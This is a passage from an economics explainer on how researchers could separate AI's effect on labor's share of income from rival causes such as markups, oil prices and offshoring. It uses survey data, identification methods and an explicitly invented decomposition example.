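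If the customers are American businesses, the $400,000 is a cost that reduces their value added. GDP then rises only if AI helps them produce more, or if they use the computing to develop software or AI models, which the accounts treat as investment. Servers also wear out quickly. If this one lasts four years, it loses $250,000 of value a year. Subtracting that from the $300,000 it adds to GDP when it serves consumers leaves $50,000.

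## How to tell AI's effect from its rivals

A two-point fall in labor's share looks the same in the official figures whether AI, higher markups or higher oil prices caused it. But each of these causes also changes other things, such as wages, hours and profits, so an economist can rule out some causes by looking at several of these measures together.

### Causes with different fingerprints

Bergholt and colleagues used this idea to divide the US decline among four causes. They ran a model economy 10,000 times under different assumptions, including elasticities of substitution from 0.5 to 1.5, and noted which way each cause moved output, wages, hours and profits. The directions in the table held after four years in almost every run. "Up" and "down" mean higher or lower than they would otherwise have been. The last column gives their estimates from US data for 1983 to 2018.

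| Cause | Output | Hourly wages | Hours | Profits | Estimated effect on labor's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | up | down | down | left open | lasting fall |
| Weaker worker bargaining | up | down | up | left open | brief fall, then about zero |
| Higher markups | down | down | left open | up | lasting fall |
| Cheaper investment goods | up | up | left open | up | lasting rise |

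To get these estimates, they predicted each quarter's output, wages, hours and profits from the previous year's figures and treated the prediction errors as the work of the four causes. Many ways of dividing the errors fit the data equally well, so they kept only those in which each cause had the right signs four years later. The labor share then follows by arithmetic:

*% change in labor share = % change in hourly wages + % change in hours − % change in output*

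On these estimates, automation accounts for at least half of the variation in labor's share over periods of up to ten years. Markups come second and matter most after 2009. If anything, cheaper investment goods raised the share, which implies an elasticity of substitution below 1.

Part of the result for automation comes from the assumptions. If automation lowers wages and hours by 0.5% each and raises output by 1%, labor's share falls by 2%. Each of these changes lowers the share, so the data determine only how far it falls. With the other causes, the changes in wages, hours and output partly cancel, which makes a large decline harder to explain. Bergholt and colleagues say this is why the data favor automation.

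Automation and markups remained the main causes when they changed the four-year horizon or treated software and research as expenses. When they forced the elasticity above 1, markups accounted for about half of the variation after ten years, but cheaper investment was still unimportant. The method also worked fairly well on artificial data whose true causes they knew. In all these tests, though, they assumed that automation lowers wages and hours.

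That assumption may be wrong for AI. In their appendix, Bergholt and colleagues consider automation that makes the whole economy more productive. Wages then rise in the long run, though they may fall for the first few years while firms build up capital. If AI raised productivity enough to raise wages within four years, output, wages and profits would all rise, and the method would attribute AI's effect to cheaper investment.

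The method also has to assign every unexpected change in the data to one of its four causes. Higher oil prices lower output and real wages, and they may raise total profits if oil producers gain more than other firms lose. The method would then count the oil shock as a rise in markups. Bergholt and colleagues accept that offshoring could have effects in the same directions as automation. They added superstar firms as a fifth cause, identified by rising wages and falling hours, and found that these firms explained much of the variation in productivity but little of that in labor's share.

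### What six causes predict

More kinds of evidence can separate more causes, so the next table adds the split between capital and profit, the timing, and differences between countries. Its last column shows where another cause predicts the same thing.

| Cause | Wages and hours | Output per hour | Capital and profit shares | Timing | Between countries | Same prediction as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
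| AI automation | Hours down in exposed jobs, wages up or down | Up | Capital up, profit up at AI suppliers | Follows AI use, so mostly since 2025 | Larger falls where firms use more AI | Offshoring: hours, output per hour, capital |
| Higher markups | Both down | Little change | Capital down, profit up | When competition weakens | Depends on competition in each country | Weaker bargaining: wages, profit |
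| Weaker bargaining | Wages down, hours up | Flat or slightly down | Capital flat, profit up | After changes in unions or labor law | Larger falls where workers lost most protection | Cyclical recovery: wages, hours, profit |
| Offshoring | Both down in exposed jobs | Up | Capital up | Follows imports of goods and services | Falls where work leaves, unclear where it arrives | AI automation: hours, output per hour, capital |
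| Cyclical recovery | Hours up, wages lag | Up | Capital down, profit up | After a recession, then reverses | Follows each country's own cycle | Weaker bargaining: wages, hours, profit |
| Accounting change | No change | Recorded level up | Capital or profit up | At a rule change, or as software spending grows | Only where statisticians use the rule | AI automation: output per hour, capital |

AI automation and offshoring are the hardest pair to separate. When the bakery replaced its own dough with imported dough, its value added per hour rose from $33 to $40 and its labor share fell, much as if a machine had made the dough. Trade data can help, because imports of office services should rise if an American insurer sends its clerks' work abroad, but not if AI does the work.

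Data on hours worked can help distinguish weaker bargaining power from higher markups because, as Stansbury and Summers argue, only weaker bargaining power makes hiring cheaper, which should raise hours. A cyclical recovery can look like weaker bargaining power for several years, but labor's share should recover as the expansion matures. An accounting change is the easiest explanation to check because researchers can recalculate labor's share under the old rules.

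The main alternative to AI as an explanation for the latest fall in labor's share is a rise in oil prices, which affects wages and profit much as a higher markup does. The effect of oil prices should be largest in industries that produce oil or use a lot of energy, and it should fade when oil gets cheaper.

AI can also raise profits, so a rising profit share is not evidence against AI as the cause. The table is most useful when several columns point to the same cause.

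### What counts as using AI

To test whether labor's share falls more where firms use more AI, an economist needs to know which firms use it. Babina (2026), in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, warns that different datasets can lead to different conclusions because they measure different things. Some cover the invention of AI, others cover its use, some count only AI that firms build themselves, and some reflect what investors believe a firm is doing.

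Suppose the bakery rents an AI service to plan its orders. It would score zero on a count of AI patents. It would also score zero on a count of employees with AI skills, such as the measure that Babina, Fedyk and colleagues built from résumés in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*. In *Research in Commotion*, Soto measures AI research by comparing what companies tell investors on conference calls with leading AI papers. That measure would miss the bakery, which holds no such calls. An exposure score is based on the tasks bakers do, so renting the service wouldn't change it. Only a survey of AI use or a record of spending would count the bakery as a user.

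Babina reports that between 2018 and 2024, productivity grew about one percentage point a year faster at US public companies whose AI investment rose by one standard deviation more. The gains built up over several years. But she used AI-skilled staff as the measure of investment, so the result may not apply to the many firms that only rent AI.

The main official source on AI use is a Census Bureau survey of American businesses, conducted every two weeks. Until October 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in producing goods or services. In November it began asking about use in any business function, and the share of businesses reporting AI use jumped from 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). Anyone who overlooked the new wording would think that AI use had risen sharply just before labor's share dropped. By early October 2026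 the figure was 24.6%, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, and the Bureau has reworded the question again.

Comparisons between countries also depend on how the survey question is worded. The European survey covers the use of eight specific technologies for any business purpose. In early 2025 about 7% of American firms reported using AI under the old Census question, and the St. Louis Fed estimates that an any-purpose measure like Europe's would have given 34%. The United States could therefore appear to use AI much less than some European countries or about as much.

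Counting firms also gives a corner shop as much weight as Walmart. Using a special edition of the Census survey, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when weighted by employment. For studying labor's share, weighting by value added would be better still. A yes-or-no question about AI use also combines different kinds of use. Employment tended to fall at firms that built AI into business functions such as marketing or accounting, but Bonney and colleagues found no such link for individual employees' use of AI in tasks like writing, once they accounted for the firm's own use.

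Spending on AI would be the most useful measure, because economists could compare it with the pay it might have replaced. In *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, Goldschlag (2026) notes that a yearly Census survey is due to ask about AI spending, starting with its 2025 edition. Those results will take a long time to appear, since the latest edition published by mid-2026 was for 2023.

### Asking executives

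Another approach is to ask executives directly. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, asked 734 financial executives how much AI had changed revenue, employment and other results at their companies. If the executives can answer accurately, their answers exclude the effects of confounders that trouble other studies, such as oil prices and the business cycle.

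The executives' answers are not fully consistent. When asked directly, they said AI had raised output per worker by an average of 1.8% in 2025, according to an earlier version of the paper by Baslandze and colleagues. Their separate answers about revenue and employment imply a gain of only 0.6%. Baslandze and colleagues think the revenue arrives later, which is plausible, but executives who have just paid for AI may also overrate it.

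If AI raises revenue per worker by 0.6%, the lower figure, and doesn't change pay per worker, labor's share falls by about 0.3 percentage points. The executives expected a gain of 1.8% for 2026, which would lower the share by almost one point. They also expected AI to reduce total employment by less than 0.4%. Most of the fall would therefore come from extra revenue that did not go into pay, and a study that counted only lost jobs would miss it. Both estimates of the fall are probably too high, because some of the extra revenue comes at competitors' expense.

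Surveys that ask only about jobs find very little effect from AI. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, compares two rounds of Census survey answers. In the winter of 2023–24, 2.6% of businesses said AI had reduced their employment in the previous six months. Two years later, 2.0% said so, and slightly more said AI had increased their employment.

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI*, and nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on employment or productivity in the past three years. American executives and employees have incompatible expectations about AI's effect on jobs, according to the NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*. Executives expect AI to cut employment at their firms by 1.2% over the next three years, while employees expect it to add 0.5%.

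Goldschlag expects executives' reports of AI's effects to become less reliable over time. Once a firm has reorganized around AI, bought other equipment and hired different people, its executives can no longer tell which change had which effect, so the reports are worth collecting now. They still can't be used to find the missing intercept, because no executive can observe what AI did to wages across the economy.

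### Natural experiments

A natural experiment is an event that gives some firms AI, or takes it away, for reasons unrelated to how those firms are doing. Suppose an AI supplier is short of computing power and uses a lottery to admit half the bakeries on its waiting list. Over the next year, labor's share falls from 60% to 57% at the bakeries that got in and from 60% to 59% at those still waiting. The one-point fall at the waiting bakeries came from things that affected both groups, such as more expensive flour. AI caused the other two points of the three-point fall at the bakeries that got in.

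An outage at one AI company is sudden and affects its customers but not those of its competitors. Outages usually last only hours, though, so people postpone their work or do it by hand, and firms don't hire or fire anyone in response. Outages can show how much firms depend on AI, but they are nearly useless for studying labor's share.

If a government blocks a model for several months, firms have time to change their staffing. But many will switch to another model, which makes AI's effect look smaller than it is. The government may also change its trade or technology policy at the same time.

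A price cut reaches all customers at once, so an economist has to compare firms that had many uses for cheaper AI with firms that had few. Those groups may have been on different trends before the cut. Staggered rollouts are more promising, provided the supplier rather than the customers chooses the order.

Usually the customers do choose, as in a study by Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Labor, Despite AI*. They linked a large Census survey to tax records and looked at firms that began using AI in 2021 or 2022. Within each firm, they compared workers in the tenth of occupations most exposed to AI with their colleagues, from two years before adoption to two years after. In simplified form:

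*wage growth = worker's usual growth + firm's growth that year + β × exposed + other factors*

They estimated *β* separately for each year before and after adoption. Wages grew 2% to 3% faster for the exposed workers after their firms adopted AI, which suggests that AI made those workers more valuable.

But the firms chose when to adopt AI. A hospital might adopt it just when it needs more data specialists, whose pay would then rise even without AI. The second term of the equation removes anything that affected the whole firm, including any firm-wide effect of AI, so the comparison has its own missing intercept and can't measure that effect. The average also hides that exposed workers fell behind by about 6% to 7% at firms that were shedding labor. Chequer and colleagues caution that their survey may miss much of what modern AI does, and they are repeating the work with firms that adopted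 chatbots.

Even a perfect version of the lottery would estimate only AI's effect on wages. Estimating its effect on labor's share would also require each firm's payroll and value added. It would help to run the lottery between towns, giving access to every bakery in some towns and none in the others. Comparing whole towns would account for customers who switched between local bakeries and for changes in local wages. Estimating effects on the entire country would still require a model.

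### Dividing a two-point fall

Suppose labor's share falls from 55% to 53% over three years and an economist wants to know how much of the fall AI caused. She first has to describe an alternative world to compare with the real one. In the one she chooses, AI stays as capable and as expensive as it was at the start, and companies save the money they would have spent on newer systems. Oil prices, competition, trade and labor law still change as they did in reality.

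The figures in the table are invented to show the method.

| Cause | Effect on labor's share, points | Range |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over workers' tasks | −0.6 | −1.0 to −0.2 |
| Extra profit and investment at AI suppliers | −0.2 | −0.4 to −0.1 |
| Dearer oil | −0.5 | −0.8 to −0.2 |
| Higher markups unrelated to AI | −0.4 | −0.8 to 0 |
| Weaker bargaining and offshoring | −0.2 | −0.4 to 0 |
| More spending on other software, recorded as investment | −0.3 | −0.4 to −0.2 |
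| Tight labor market late in the expansion | +0.3 | +0.1 to +0.5 |
| More capital per worker, apart from AI | +0.2 | 0 to +0.4 |
| Interaction of AI and higher markups | −0.2 | −0.4 to 0 |
| Unexplained | −0.1 | limited to ±0.5 |
| Total | −2.0 | |

Each estimate needs its own evidence, because if she chose any of them to make the total come out right, the total wouldn't show that the estimates were correct. She could estimate AI's effect on tasks from a lottery like the one above, scale it up by AI use, and adjust for economy-wide wages with a model. She can find the effect of software by recalculating the share under the old accounting rules, and estimate the change in markups from data on prices and costs.

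AI's takeover of tasks interacts with higher markups in the same way that the bakery's machine interacted with its rival's closure. Alone, the takeover would lower the share by 0.6 points and the markups would lower it by 0.4, but together they lower it by 1.2, which is 0.2 more than the sum. In the alternative world without AI, markups still rise, so the extra 0.2 disappears. AI's full effect is therefore 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2, or one point, which is half of the fall. If markups had not risen, AI would have lowered the share by 0.8 points.

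The sum would be wrong if it left out the two causes that raise the share, because the rest add up to 2.5 points. It would also be wrong if it used the end of every range that lowers the share most. Those figures add up to 4.1 points before the unexplained part, the same overcounting as in the published research. The fixed total rules out many such combinations. For example, if AI's effect on tasks were 1.0 points and the effect of markups were 0.8, with everything else unchanged, the causes would explain 2.7 points and the unexplained part would exceed its limit.

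Taken separately, AI's three rows allow an effect of 0.3 to 1.8 points. The total also narrows that range to 0.6 to 1.6 points if the other causes have their central values.

She should fix most of this before seeing the data:

- the alternative world, and the rule that the interaction counts toward AI's effect
- the labor share series, the start and end dates, and which revision of the figures to use
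- the survey question that defines AI use, and how to weight firms
- the full list of causes, including those expected to raise the share, and the method for estimating each one
- the limit on the unexplained part, here half a point, about the size of a recent revision to the official series

The sizes of the effects remain unknown until the evidence arrives, but the researcher should decide in advance what result would count against AI as a cause. If labor's share did not fall at the firms that got access to AI through the lottery, she would have to estimate the effect of AI taking over tasks as close to zero, unless she had separate evidence that it lowered labor's share through changes elsewhere in the economy.
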